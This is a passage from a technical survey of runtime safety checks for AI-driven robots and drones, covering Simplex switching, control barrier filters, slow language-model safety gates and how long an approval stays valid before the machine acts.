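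Such a program can use part of a plan that a simple yes-or-no check would reject. If a proposed path enters the fire after 3 s, for example, the drone might still follow its first 2 s and then fly away. The trajectory ends in a state that the backup can keep safe indefinitely, so the program has to simulate only a limited time to prove safety for all later times. In Agrawal and colleagues' simulations, this took between a third and a tenth of the time needed by model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a sequence of future commands. The proof assumes that the drone knows the fire's maximum rate of spread. The method also needs a backup, and some machines don't have one everywhere they operate. A car on a railway crossing, for instance, can't treat stopping as safe.

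### Monitoring the time between plans

A check on the content of each plan won't reveal that the next plan is late. Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, address this with a supervisor for driverless cars, developed at the Technical University of Munich. It runs on a separate small processor, so a fault in the main computer is less likely to affect it. The supervisor rejects trajectories that exceed the car's limits on acceleration, curvature or turning rate, and scores the rest for plausibility. A "time safeguard" also issues a negative verdict if

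$$t - t_{\text{recv}} > T_{\max}$$

where $t$ is the current time, $t_{\text{recv}}$ is when the last valid trajectory arrived and $T_{\max}$ is the longest permitted gap. In the horizon formula, this enforces $h$. It doesn't enforce $L$, because a trajectory can arrive punctually and still rest on an old observation. A designer would have to attach the observation time to each trajectory and test that as well.

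Moller and colleagues timed the trajectory checks on the small processor and on a much faster desktop computer:

| | Small real-time processor | Desktop computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.10 ms | 0.17 ms |
| Longest of 800 | 1.20 ms | 1.53 ms |

The desktop computer was over six times faster on average, but its slowest check took longer than any on the small processor. The small processor is the better choice for a supervisor because $L$ has to cover the slow cases. Its check times also stayed close together in three further runs of 10,000 trajectories each, apart from a few outliers.

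The prototype leaves out the most demanding parts of the job. It has no collision check, partly because the small processor can't run a full one, and no fallback for when it rejects a trajectory. Moller and colleagues tested it with recorded trajectories, not in a working control loop. When they inserted artificial gaps between trajectories, the supervisor detected them but only logged warnings. Message delivery sometimes slowed down under heavy load, and the times in the table exclude these delays. The 1.2 ms result is good evidence that tests of physical limits can be fast and regular on a cheap processor, but weak evidence of how long a complete approval would take.

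### Models that output blocks of actions

A robot whose model produces a block of actions at once can carry out the old block while the model computes a new one, much as it follows an approved stretch during checks. Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAIL*, used this to make robots work up to 3.2 times faster than the people who had demonstrated the tasks. They derived a limit on how quickly a robot can use up a block without running out of commands:

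$$H_p\,\delta > \delta_{\text{delay}} + H_c\,\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta > \frac{\delta_{\text{delay}}}{H_p - H_c}$$

$H_p$ is the number of actions in a block, $\delta$ is the time per action, and $\delta_{\text{delay}}$ is the time from requesting sensor data to receiving the next block. The model uses the last $H_c$ actions of the old block to make the new block follow smoothly.

In the simulations, a block had 32 actions, and the demonstrations had one action every 50 ms. Suppose a smooth join needs four actions. With the example robot's delay of 0.66 s, each action must last at least 24 ms, so the robot could work about twice as fast as the demonstration. With a delay of 3.2 s, each action must last at least 114 ms, so the robot would work at less than half the demonstrated speed.

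Meeting this inequality prevents pauses but doesn't make the motion safe. A block that passes a safety check must also leave time to stop. With the example robot's delay and stopping time, the block would have to last $h + T_{\text{stop}}$, or 1.66 s, and the check would have to predict motion up to 2.3 s after the observation. At the demonstrated speed, 32 actions last only 1.6 s, so a separate controller would have to carry out part of the stop. A longer block would help, but Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues note that it is hard for models to predict actions accurately over a longer period.

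### Waiting for a slow language model

Running a slow check on every stretch of motion is mostly wasteful if dangers are rare. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) introduced AESOP, a system that consults a slow language model only when something looks unusual. It was designed for situations such as a fire at a delivery drone's landing site, where the drone could land normally but shouldn't.

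A fast detector lists the objects in each camera image and uses a small language model to turn this description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector then compares the embedding with stored ones from the drone's ordinary flights. If none is similar, it raises an alarm. The slow model then reads the description and decides whether to continue or use one of several recovery options, such as landing in a field.

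The difficulty is that the drone may fly past the field before the slow model answers. AESOP's planner therefore calculates a normal trajectory and several recovery trajectories at every step, subject to these conditions:

$$u^i_t = u^0_t, \qquad u^i_{t:t+K} = u^j_{t:t+K}, \qquad x^i_{t+T+1} \in \mathcal{X}^i_R$$

Here $u$ is a command, $x$ is the drone's state, 0 marks the normal trajectory, and $i$ and $j$ mark recovery trajectories. The first condition makes the next command the same in every trajectory, so flying normally for one more step still leaves recovery options available. The second keeps the recovery trajectories identical for $K$ steps, the longest time the slow model may take. The third requires each recovery trajectory to reach its own safe region, $\mathcal{X}^i_R$, within the planning horizon $T$.

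After an alarm, the drone follows the shared part of the recovery trajectories, and the planner shortens $K$ and $T$ as time passes. In practice the drone usually slows down. When the slow model's answer arrives, the drone either resumes its task or branches off to the chosen region. Each second the slow model takes adds one second to the horizon rather than two, because the drone starts the slow check once per alarm and the fast detector handles the regular cycle.

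Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone stays within its limits, always has at least one recovery option, and reaches the chosen region within $T + 1$ steps of the alarm. The theorem assumes that the planner can find a valid set of trajectories at the start, that the drone can remain in each recovery region once it arrives, and that the slow model returns its choice within $K$ steps. It also treats the drone's motion as exactly predictable and the safe areas as fixed, so it doesn't cover gusts or a person walking into the landing site. It doesn't guarantee that the detector will detect a danger or that the slow model's choice will be good.

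Sinha and colleagues tested the planner in 500 simulated scenarios with a dangerous anomaly at a random time. They allowed 1.5 s for the slow model and planned 4 s ahead, which left 2.5 s to reach a recovery region. AESOP reached the region chosen by the model in every scenario. A planner that kept recovery trajectories ready but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23 per cent, and one that planned a recovery only after the model answered succeeded in 15 per cent. The theorem predicts a perfect score when its assumptions hold, so AESOP's result is weak evidence of reliability outside a simulation. The small gap between the other two planners is more informative, because it shows that keeping a recovery plan ready did little good when the drone flew on as normal while waiting and the plan went out of date.

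The researchers also measured how long each component took on a Jetson AGX Orin, with the larger language models running on remote servers:

| Component | Average time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 23 ms | 19 ms |
| Object detector | 25 ms | 2 ms |
| Small embedding model (MPNet) | 28 ms | 5 ms |
| Larger embedding model (Mistral) | 320 ms | 80 ms |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with written reasoning | 3.1 s | 0.85 s |
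| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 18.9 s | 3.9 s |

The object detector and small embedding model together take 53 ms, fast enough for the whole fast loop to run about ten times a second. The slow model is harder to fit in. The simulation allowed it 1.5 s, based on another group's report on GPT-4 in a conversational format, but GPT-4 took more than twelve times as long when it wrote out its reasoning. In a text-based test on an air taxi, GPT-4 judged 90 per cent of anomalies correctly with written reasoning and 79 per cent when it gave only a short answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo managed 77 per cent even with written reasoning.

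For flights with a real drone, Sinha and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo. They sent it 500 requests and set $K$ to 4.3 s, the 95th percentile of the response times, with a planning horizon of 10 s. About one answer in twenty would therefore arrive too late for the theorem to apply, although none did in their few test flights. For GPT-4 with written reasoning, setting $K$ two standard deviations above the average response time to cover most answers would have made it about 27 s. These models are now old, so a designer would have to measure $K$ again for a current one.

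Each false alarm also slows the drone until the slow model responds. In the text-based tests, the researchers set the detector's threshold so that about 95 per cent of ordinary observations passed. At ten observations a second, the other 5 per cent would cause a false alarm every 2 s on average, although similar images would tend to cause alarms in clusters.

A drone that can hover, or a wheeled robot that can stand still, could remain able to recover for 27 s if its surroundings stayed safe. But it would lose working time with every alarm, because it would have to stay in place while the check ran.

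## Keeping a fast check in the loop and slow checks above it

A slow check doesn't have to delay every movement if what it checks changes slowly. If the example robot has permission to enter the cold store when it sets off, it will usually still have permission ten seconds later, so one check can cover the whole trip. But its distance from a trolley changes with every command, so it needs checking each time. Designers therefore keep a fast check inside the control loop and put slower checks of goals and plans in the layers above. AESOP, for example, divides the work between a fast detector and a slow language model.

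Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a drone with a check at each layer. The innermost check keeps the aircraft stable, the next examines the commands that steer it between waypoints, a third examines the waypoints, and the outermost examines the tasks in the mission plan. The example robot could divide its checks in a similar way:

| Check | What it examines | When it runs |
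|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance and speed | Each command | Every 50 ms |
| Collisions along the route | Each plan | Every few seconds |
| Language-model check of meaning | Goal, load and route | Once a trip, and after any change |
| Human approval | Entry to restricted areas | Before the trip |

Suppose the fast check takes 5 ms. With 100 ms for sensing and actuation and up to 50 ms until the next reading, the robot begins to brake within 155 ms of an obstacle coming into view. It could drive safely at about 2.9 m/s among stationary obstacles, compared with 1.5 m/s if it had to run all four checks on each new plan before starting the next. Only the fast check uses any of the feedback loop's delay margin.

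Gao and colleagues note that slow planning and fast correction can coexist only if their outputs stay consistent. If the fast check keeps stopping the robot on a route the planner keeps proposing, the robot will stay safe but never reach its destination. The fast check should therefore report its interventions to the planner.

### The Simplex arrangement

Nobody can fully verify a large AI model, so the fast check must keep the machine safe whatever the model proposes. The Simplex arrangement does this with an untrusted primary controller, a verified backup controller and a decision module that switches between them. At each step:

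1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state to which the command would lead.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state, the module passes the command on. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

The third step requires that the machine can still avoid a collision, not just that it hasn't had one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no controller can save. The safe set contains only states from which the machine can avoid harm indefinitely. For a robot with free distance $d$, speed $v$ and braking deceleration $a$, these are the states where $v^2 \le 2ad$. At 2 m/s, the example robot reaches the edge of this set when it has 1 m of free distance left.

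The proof of safety doesn't depend on the primary controller, so a designer can replace the AI model without verifying the decision module and backup again. The decision module can also be fast. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) calculated in advance the states from which a path-following robot's backup controllers could recover. While the robot was driving, the decision module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

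Auto GCAS, a system of this kind, protects F-16 fighters from hitting the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. Around the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had recognised the danger but could not control the student's aircraft.

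Auto GCAS waits until a recovery is nearly too late, because pilots would switch off a system that interfered unnecessarily. Its designers decided from flight tests that a recovery wasn't a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 s to spare. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause an accident. The fast check therefore depends on slower information about what the aircraft is doing.

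### The control-barrier filter

A Simplex switch replaces the whole command, often with a hard stop. A safety filter changes the command only as much as it needs to. The usual method is a control barrier function, $h(x)$, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. At each step, the filter solves

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

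Here $x$ is the machine's state, $u_{\text{des}}$ is the proposed command, $U$ is the set of commands the actuators can carry out, and $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the command $u$. The function $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and is zero when $h$ is zero. The filter picks the command in $U$ that is closest to $u_{\text{des}}$ without shrinking the safety margin $h$ too quickly. At the edge of the safe set, where $h$ is zero, the filter doesn't allow the margin to shrink at all.

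Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car driving straight at a wall. For the example robot, the barrier function is $h = 2ad - v^2$. If $u$ is the robot's acceleration, then $\dot h = -2v(a+u)$. Choosing $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, where $\gamma$ is a constant, gives

$$u \le -a + \frac{\gamma\,(2ad - v^2)}{2v}$$

With $a$ = 2 m/s², $v$ = 2 m/s and $\gamma$ = 2 per second, the limit is $u \le 2d - 4$. Suppose the planner asks the robot to hold its speed. The table shows the response if the robot is driving at 2 m/s when it detects an obstacle at each distance:

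| Free distance | Highest acceleration allowed | Filter's command | Simplex command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 1 m/s² | Hold speed | Hold speed |
| 2.0 m | 0 | Hold speed | Hold speed |
| 1.5 m | −1 m/s² | Brake at half strength | Hold speed |
| 1.0 m | −2 m/s² | Brake at full strength | Brake at full strength |

A smaller $\gamma$ makes the robot brake earlier and more gently, and a larger one makes the filter behave more like a Simplex switch. Full braking meets the limit everywhere in the safe set, so the optimisation always has a solution. Without this property, the filter could fail to find a safe command when the robot needs one.

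The robot's filter needs only one line of arithmetic, but a machine with many joints has to solve an optimisation problem. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, point out that general-purpose solvers stop when the numerical error is small enough, which doesn't directly limit the number of steps. When such a solver fails, the designer can't tell whether a safe command exists. For a single safety constraint and separate limits on each actuator, their algorithm finds the exact answer in at most $2n$ steps for $n$ actuators, so an arm with seven joints would need at most 14.

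Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier filters avoid chatter, the rapid back-and-forth that switching can cause. Jäger and colleagues list chatter among the filters' main faults, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can repeatedly turn the constraint on and off. Both may be right, since a filter that responds smoothly to an exact state can still pass on the jitter of a noisy measurement.

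### When the filter takes time to answer

The optimisation assumes that the filter responds instantly. Suppose the robot is driving at 2 m/s when an obstacle appears from behind a rack, leaving 1 m of free distance, which is just enough to stop under full braking. If the filter takes 50 ms and the robot holds its speed meanwhile, the robot stops 10 cm inside its 0.5 m clearance. If the filter took 462 ms, the robot would hit the obstacle.

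Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, work out how much computing time a barrier filter can bear. They use a residual that shows how close a command is to breaking the barrier condition:

$$r(x,u) = -\dot h(x,u) - \alpha(h(x)) + \bar d\,\lVert \nabla h(x) \rVert$$

In this formula, $\dot h$ leaves out disturbances, and the last term allows for the worst disturbance, of size $\bar d$. A command is acceptable when its residual is zero or negative. The filter then works as follows:

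1. It starts computing a new command from the current state. The old command stays in force for $T$ seconds while the state drifts.
2. The old command's residual can rise by up to $aT$ in this time, so it must be no higher than $-aT$ at the start.
3. The new command takes effect after $T$ seconds, even if the solver finishes early. Its residual may have risen by $bT$ since the start of the computation.
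4. The solver therefore has to meet a tightened constraint, $r \le -\delta$, so that the residual is still low enough for the new command to stay in force safely during the next computation.

The last step requires $-\delta + bT < -aT - \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a small reserve. The margin $\delta$ also can't exceed $\delta_{\text{feas}}$, the largest margin achievable in every safe state. Together these conditions give

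$$(a+b)T + \kappa < \delta < \delta_{\text{feas}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T < \frac{\delta_{\text{feas}} - \kappa}{a+b}$$

Ogri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated spacecraft approaching a target:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ | Time from starting a computation to applying its result | 0.05 s |
| $a$ | Fastest rise in the residual of the command in force | 0.134 per s² |
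| $b$ | Fastest rise in the residual of the command being computed | 0.134 per s² |
| $\kappa$ | Reserve that gives the filter time to start a computation | 0.001 per s |
| $\delta$ | Margin required of each new command | 0.0153 per s |
| $\delta_{\text{feas}}$ | Largest margin achievable in every safe state | 0.0163 per s |

The longest time allowed is (0.01626 − 0.001) / 0.2677, or 57 ms. At 50 ms, $\delta$ must be between 0.0144 and 0.0163, so the chosen value works. At 60 ms, $\delta$ would have to be above 0.0171 and below 0.0163, which is impossible.

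A limit of 57 ms seems strict, since a spacecraft moving at 0.2 m/s would travel only about a centimetre in that time. This is partly because $a$ and $b$ are worst-case rates over the whole safe set. A longer computing time would invalidate the proof but wouldn't necessarily cause a collision.

The example robot's barrier function would allow no computing time. At the edge of its safe set, full braking only just meets the condition, so $\delta_{\text{feas}}$ is zero. To use this method, the designer would have to choose a smaller safe set that leaves braking power in reserve everywhere.

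The spacecraft's filter also starts a computation only when the old command's safety margin is running low or the command differs too much from the one the main controller requests. In the 120 s simulation, this filter called the optimiser 142 times, compared with 2,401 times for filters that ran every 50 ms. Only four of the 142 calls were triggered by the safety margin. Making fewer calls frees the processor for other work but doesn't make any single call faster, and Ogri and colleagues say the reduction is specific to this trajectory, disturbance and tuning.

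The simulation is weaker evidence that ignoring the delay is dangerous. A periodic filter without the tightened constraint briefly violated the barrier condition, but the spacecraft never left its safe set. It did leave the safe set when it had no filter.

The guarantee assumes that the filter knows the exact state, that computing never takes longer than $T$, and that the actuators are strong enough to provide the margin. It also covers only linear systems with bounded disturbances. The exact-state assumption may not hold because, as Or notes, a monitor for AI-driven machines has to judge whether the state estimate is reliable. The timing assumption rules out using the 462 ms chain's p95 as $T$, since about 5% of runs take longer than that.

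### Filters for very short control periods

A check inside an electric motor drive's control loop may have very little time to run. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) tested a safety filter on a motor whose controller issues a command every 150 µs. The 462 ms chain would take 3,080 of these control periods.

A set-based filter relies on a set that engineers calculate in advance. For the motor, it contains the electric currents from which some available voltage can always keep the next currents within limits. A simple version accepts any command that keeps the currents inside the set, but it intervenes abruptly at the edge. Wabersich and colleagues turn the set into a barrier function by measuring how far the current state is from its centre, as a fraction of the distance to the edge in that direction. If the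 state is 80 per cent of the way out, $h$ is 0.2. The filter then requires

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-s)\,h(x_k)$$

where $k$ counts control steps and $s$ is the largest share of the remaining margin that one step may use. With $s$ = 1, the filter acts only at the edge. With $s$ = 0.2, it starts earlier and changes the command more gently.

To make the filter fast enough, the researchers solved the optimisation problem for every possible situation before running the motor. The solution consists of 127 regions, each with its own simple formula. The controller only has to find the right region and apply its formula, which takes at most 28.04 µs and leaves about 122 µs of the control period.

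This works well for a motor model with only two currents. Larger systems take longer:

| Check | Machine | Control period | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed set-based filter | Electric motor | 0.15 ms | 0.028 ms at worst |
| Set-based filter solved at each step | Simulated chain of five pendulums | 100 ms | 3.4 ms on average |
| Set-based filter using predicted motion | Simulated car steering | 50 ms | 5.95 ms on average |
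| Simplex decision module | Path-following robot | Over 41 ms | 4.13 ms at worst |

All four checks are much faster than a language model, because engineers have already worked out what counts as safe.

### Slow gates for tasks, actions and commitments

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, place slow checks at three points above a robot's control loop. A general AI model, such as GPT-6 Astra, plans the work, and a separate model scores the safety of each step from camera images and a written policy:

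- **Task gate:** reviews the instruction before planning begins and can end the task.
- **Action gate:** reviews each action or skill before it starts.
- **Commit gate:** pauses a long skill just before the robot opens its gripper or pours something.

Suppose a user asks the robot to put a cup of water on a coaster, and a laptop is between the cup and the coaster. The task gate approves the request because the goal is harmless. The action gate rejects a route over the laptop, so the planner proposes a detour. The commit gate then checks that the space above the coaster is still clear before the robot releases the cup.

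Each gate call takes about 1.5 to 2 s because the reviewing model returns a score instead of writing an explanation. A general-purpose model took 12 to 20 s. Zhu and colleagues report that the gates and policy lengthened the average run by only 1.66 per cent, from 245.21 to 249.28 s, although the ten or more calls a task needed in early tests should add at least 15 s. The runs may have saved time elsewhere, perhaps by ending unsafe tasks early, or the small difference may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. Each action still has to wait for its gate. An arm can usually stand still for 2 s, but a robot driving at 2 m/s would cover 4 m in that time.

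The researchers tested LEASH on 92 simulated tasks, with three runs each, and 13 tasks on a real arm, with one run each. They counted a run as harmful if it caused damage or probably would have without intervention:

| Planning model | Harmful runs in simulation, without and with LEASH | Harmful runs on the real arm, without and with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2%, 0% | 15.4%, 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5%, 1.4% | 38.5%, 0% |
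| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1%, 5.8% | 15.4%, 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2%, 12.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 23.1%, 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 76.9%, 38.5% |

The share of tasks completed safely rose in every case. The simulations are fairly strong evidence that the complete system reduces harm on tasks like these. The results from the real arm are less certain, because a robot that caused harm in 20 per cent of runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 13 runs without causing any.

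The tests don't show how much of the improvement came from the gates, because LEASH also gives the planner the safety policy, which the comparison runs lacked. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe goals, and the two strongest GPT models refused the rest. More than 99.9 per cent of the actions and releases approved for these models were safe, but the models rarely proposed harmful ones, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the gates detect danger.

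The gates also miss some hazards while the arm is moving. The commit gate covers only releases and pouring, so it won't respond if a hand moves into the arm's path. Some of the harm with the weaker models came from poorly controlled motion, such as striking the table. A fast filter inside the loop is better suited to preventing such collisions.

### Hazards that nobody has modelled

A fast filter protects only against hazards that someone has specified. Suppose the example robot carries an open tin of solvent past a heater. Its filter keeps the robot 0.5 m from the heater, as it would from any obstacle, but doesn't account for the flammable vapour. Zhu and colleagues raise the same objection, using the example of a collision-free path that ends with an electronic device in water.

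The slow checks can set the limits that the filter enforces. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a language model receives a list of the objects in a scene and the name of the object a robot arm is holding. For a cup of water near a laptop, it returns three restrictions: don't move above the laptop, approach it cautiously and keep the cup upright. A program turns the first into a forbidden region above the laptop, and a barrier filter enforces all three at every step. If the arm is holding a dry sponge, it is allowed to pass over the laptop.

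Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, do something similar for mobile robots. Their language model converts an instruction such as "slow down on the carpet" into an object, a distance and speed limits. It runs separately from the control loop, so the filter keeps enforcing the existing limits while the model works. For the tin of solvent, a slow check could read the label and set the filter to keep the robot 5 m from heaters. The language model would then run once per load instead of once per command.

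This fails if the slow check misses the hazard. Brunke and colleagues' system gives each object the closest label from a fixed list of categories, so it might label a tin of solvent as an ordinary can, and the language model would then have no basis for restricting it.

A limit can also lose its meaning when it is translated into a check. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) notes that keeping a person safe may depend on distance, force, temperature and the object being carried, all together. Feng and colleagues' format has no field for temperature or fumes. *LabGuard* (2026) translates written laboratory rules into checks that run at every control step. In its tests, better translations went with fewer unsafe events, but many errors remained. In one configuration, 21 per cent of translations matched the intended rules exactly and the rate of unsafe events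 was 26 per cent. In another, 55 per cent matched exactly and the rate of unsafe events was 16 per cent.

Even a correct limit can arrive too late. If an arm puts down a sponge and picks up a cup of water, the old limits still allow it to pass over the laptop until the language model responds. The designer can prevent this by making the arm wait before lifting the cup. A moving robot may not have that option. At 2 m/s, the example robot needs 1 m to stop, so it can't stop before a new limit that begins 0.8 m ahead. A barrier filter's guarantee applies only if the machine is inside the safe set when the limit takes effect. Wabersich and colleagues' filter can bring a machine back from just outside the set, but the machine breaks the limit until it returns.

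Sometimes the new limits leave no safe way to continue the task, and stopping, the usual response, may break one of them. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* gives the example of a robot carrying a hot drink, which it may spill if it brakes abruptly.

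## Making sure an approval still holds when the action starts

A slow check above the control loop may finish seconds or minutes before the machine acts on its approval. The business-aviation association NBAA (2017) reported an extreme case from air traffic control. Controllers send instructions to aircraft over the oceans as text messages, and one satellite network kept trying to deliver each message for up to 24 hours. At least one crew acknowledged and followed an instruction to change altitude that was correct when the controller sent it, but was meant for a flight the same aircraft had made almost a day earlier.

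Software engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it still held. Attackers can exploit the gap, but ordinary changes in the surroundings can also make an approval wrong. A designer can estimate each approval's validity time, which is how long the machine can rely on it, measured from the observation it was based on. Alternatively, the machine can check again just before it acts.

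### Counting age from the observation

An approval's age has to be counted from the observation, not from the verdict, because the observation ages during every check. Network engineers measure the age of information in a similar way. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines it as the time since the source generated the newest update received. *The Age of Information in Networks* (2018) explains that when an update arrives, the age falls to the time the update spent travelling, not to zero. Likewise, a second approval based on the same image doesn't reset the age.

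ROS 2's *Quality of Service settings* include a "lifespan", after which the software discards a message. The lifespan starts when a program publishes the message, not when the robot makes the observation behind it. If the last check publishes its approval with a lifespan of 100 ms, the robot's controller could therefore accept an approval based on an image more than 660 ms old. If the designer sets no lifespan, it is usually infinite. ROS 2 also discards expired messages silently, so the controller can't distinguish an expired approval from one that nobody sent. It is safer for the controller to calculate the observation's age from the observation time attached to each action.

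### How many approvals expire

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often a verdict becomes wrong before the action starts. It used five simulated computer systems that adjust themselves while running: a wireless sensor network, a cloud-computing simulator, an online marketplace that repairs its own faults, an image-recognition service and a program that assigns jobs to servers.

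For each proposed action, a conventional program applied a fixed rule to decide whether the action was acceptable in the current state. It then applied the same rule to the same action in a state recorded several control steps later. To relate these steps to a real delay, Shraga and colleagues divide the time from observation to effect, $\Delta$, by the control period, $T_{\text{ctrl}}$, and round up:

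$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\Delta}{T_{\text{ctrl}}} \right\rceil$$

With a control period of 0.25 s, a delay of 2 s is eight steps and a delay of 2.1 s counts as nine.

After eight steps, the verdict had changed for 5.3 to 48.4 per cent of all proposed actions, depending on the system. This measure includes unacceptable actions that had become acceptable, which are missed opportunities rather than dangers. Shraga and colleagues therefore also measured expiry, the share of correct approvals that had become wrong. It ranged from 3.4 to 24.7 per cent after eight steps. The two measures come from different sets of actions, so the difference between them is meaningless.

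A faster check would help some of these systems much more than others. In the marketplace, the share of changed verdicts rose from 16.5 per cent after one step to 32.7 per cent after eight. In the sensor network and the cloud simulator, the share was already near 48 per cent after one step and hardly changed after that, so cutting the delay from eight steps to one would have made almost no difference. None of the five systems moves through physical space, and the length of a step differs between them, so a designer can't apply these percentages to a robot.

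### Estimating the validity time

Shraga and colleagues propose a remedy called the Freshness-Bounded Shield, which estimates how many steps each approval will last. It follows one measured quantity that has a safety limit, such as the share of data packets a network loses:

$$\delta_t = \min\left(\delta_{\max},\ \frac{\max(m_t, 0)}{\max(v_t, \varepsilon)}\right), \qquad v_t = 0.1\,|z_t - z_{t-1}| + 0.9\,v_{t-1}$$

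Here $\delta_t$ is the validity time in steps, $z_t$ is the measured quantity, $m_t$ is its distance from the limit (positive on the safe side), and $v_t$ is a running average of its recent change per step. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when the quantity hasn't moved, and $\delta_{\max}$ caps the result. The shield lets an approved action through if $m_t$ is positive and the approval's age in steps is no more than $\delta_t$ rounded down. Otherwise the system uses its fallback.

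Suppose a network is allowed to lose at most 10 per cent of its packets. It is losing 6 per cent, and the figure has been changing by half a percentage point per step. The margin is 4 percentage points, so the approval is valid for eight steps. With a control period of 0.25 s, the shield allows an action that takes effect 2.0 s after the observation. At 2.1 s, the observation's age rounds up to nine steps, and the shield refuses the action.

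The table shows how many of the correct approvals each rule let through had expired after eight steps. Two of the rules use only half the shield's formula.

| System | No shield | Full shield | Margin only | Recent change only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor network | 24.0% | 0% | 0% | 23.9% |
| Cloud simulator | 24.7% | 0% | 0% | 24.0% |
| Marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Image recognition | 6.8% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
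| Job assignment | 3.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.6% |

The margin-only rule had the least expiry, but a rule can achieve that by refusing too many actions. Shraga and colleagues therefore scored the sensor network's performance under each rule (higher is better). The network scored −960 both without a shield and with the full shield, −965 with the change-only rule, −1,050 with the margin-only rule and −1,200 with a fixed age limit. The full shield thus removed all the expiry without reducing performance. This comparison covers one system at one delay, so the shield may reduce performance elsewhere.

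These approvals came from the conventional program, which separates the effect of ageing from mistakes in the original check. In another test, four language models judged actions for the sensor network, and between 11.5 and 36.8 per cent of their approvals were wrong eight steps later, though some may have been wrong from the start. Shraga and colleagues did not test the shield on the language models' approvals, so its benefit with a language-model check is unknown.

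The shield can't guarantee safety because it assumes the quantity will keep changing at its recent rate. If the quantity can never change by more than $b$ per step, an approval is certain to last $m/b$ steps. If packet loss can jump by three percentage points in a step, the approval in the example is guaranteed for one step, not eight. The running average also reacts slowly. After one such jump, it rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 points per step, so the shield would still let an approval last one more step. A second jump in that step would push packet loss past the limit.

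The same weakness matters for the example robot. For a stationary obstacle, dividing the robot's spare distance by its speed gives a validity time of 750 ms, the same as its delay budget. For a person standing still, an estimate based on recent change is also 750 ms. But if that person might start walking towards the robot, the margin at 2 m/s is already negative, so the approval has no validity time.

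Yang, Belta and Tron (2019), in *Self-triggered Control for Safety Critical Systems using Control Barrier Functions*, derive a guaranteed validity time, which they call a safe period. They assume that the machine holds one command, and they limit how far its state can move in the next $t$ seconds:

$$\bar r(t) = \frac{s}{L}\left(e^{Lt} - 1\right)$$

Here $s$ is how fast the state is changing now, and $L$ limits how strongly that rate depends on the state. The safe period ends when a movement of this size could break the barrier condition. If $s$ is 2 units per second and $L$ is 1 per second, the state could move up to 1.3 units in 0.5 seconds and 12.8 units in 2 seconds. The bound grows quickly, so it is more useful for short delays. It also requires a mathematical model of the machine, and Yang and colleagues' model has no disturbances, so it wouldn't account for a pedestrian.

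### When an operator pauses the line

Some changes have no margin to measure. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assembly station waiting with its conveyor stopped. A language model takes about a second to decide to restart the conveyor, and the command then waits for an operator's confirmation. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. If the restart command still goes through, the conveyor could start while someone is working on it.

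Their system, XAIR, requires each command to carry the time of the decision, its longest permitted age and the conditions it relies on, such as "the line is running". XAIR checks all of these again just before it releases the command. The line's own controller is the first component to register a pause, but XAIR reads the line's state from a copy in a database, which lags slightly behind. The recheck can therefore fail like this:

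1. The operator's pause reaches the controller.
2. XAIR reads the copy, which still shows the line running, and releases the command.
3. The controller carries out the command on a paused line.

The same thing happens if the pause arrives just after XAIR reads the copy. To prevent this, the controller has to make the last check itself, in the same 10 ms cycle in which it starts the action. D'Agati and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In the first, the controller checks that the line is running. In the second, it keeps a version number that goes up whenever the line's state changes, and each command includes the number XAIR last read. The controller carries out the command only if that number matches the current one.

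The researchers injected pauses at various times up to 200 ms after submitting a command. In some trials they also resumed the line shortly afterwards:

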